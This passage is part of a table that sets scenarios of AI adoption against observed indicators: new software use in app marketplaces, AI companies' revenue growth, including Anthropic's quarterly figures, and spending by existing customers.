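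| Use of new software | Rises after a delay | Rises after a delay, then faster and faster | Stays flat | No increase in four app marketplaces |
| AI companies' revenue | Grows, with surges when models become good enough for new work | Growth rate keeps rising | Falls when customers finish experimenting | Anthropic's quarterly growth rose to 144%, then fell to 47% |
| Spending by existing customers | Rises | Rises at an increasing rate | Falls after the first year | About nine times as much as a year earlier at Anthropic |
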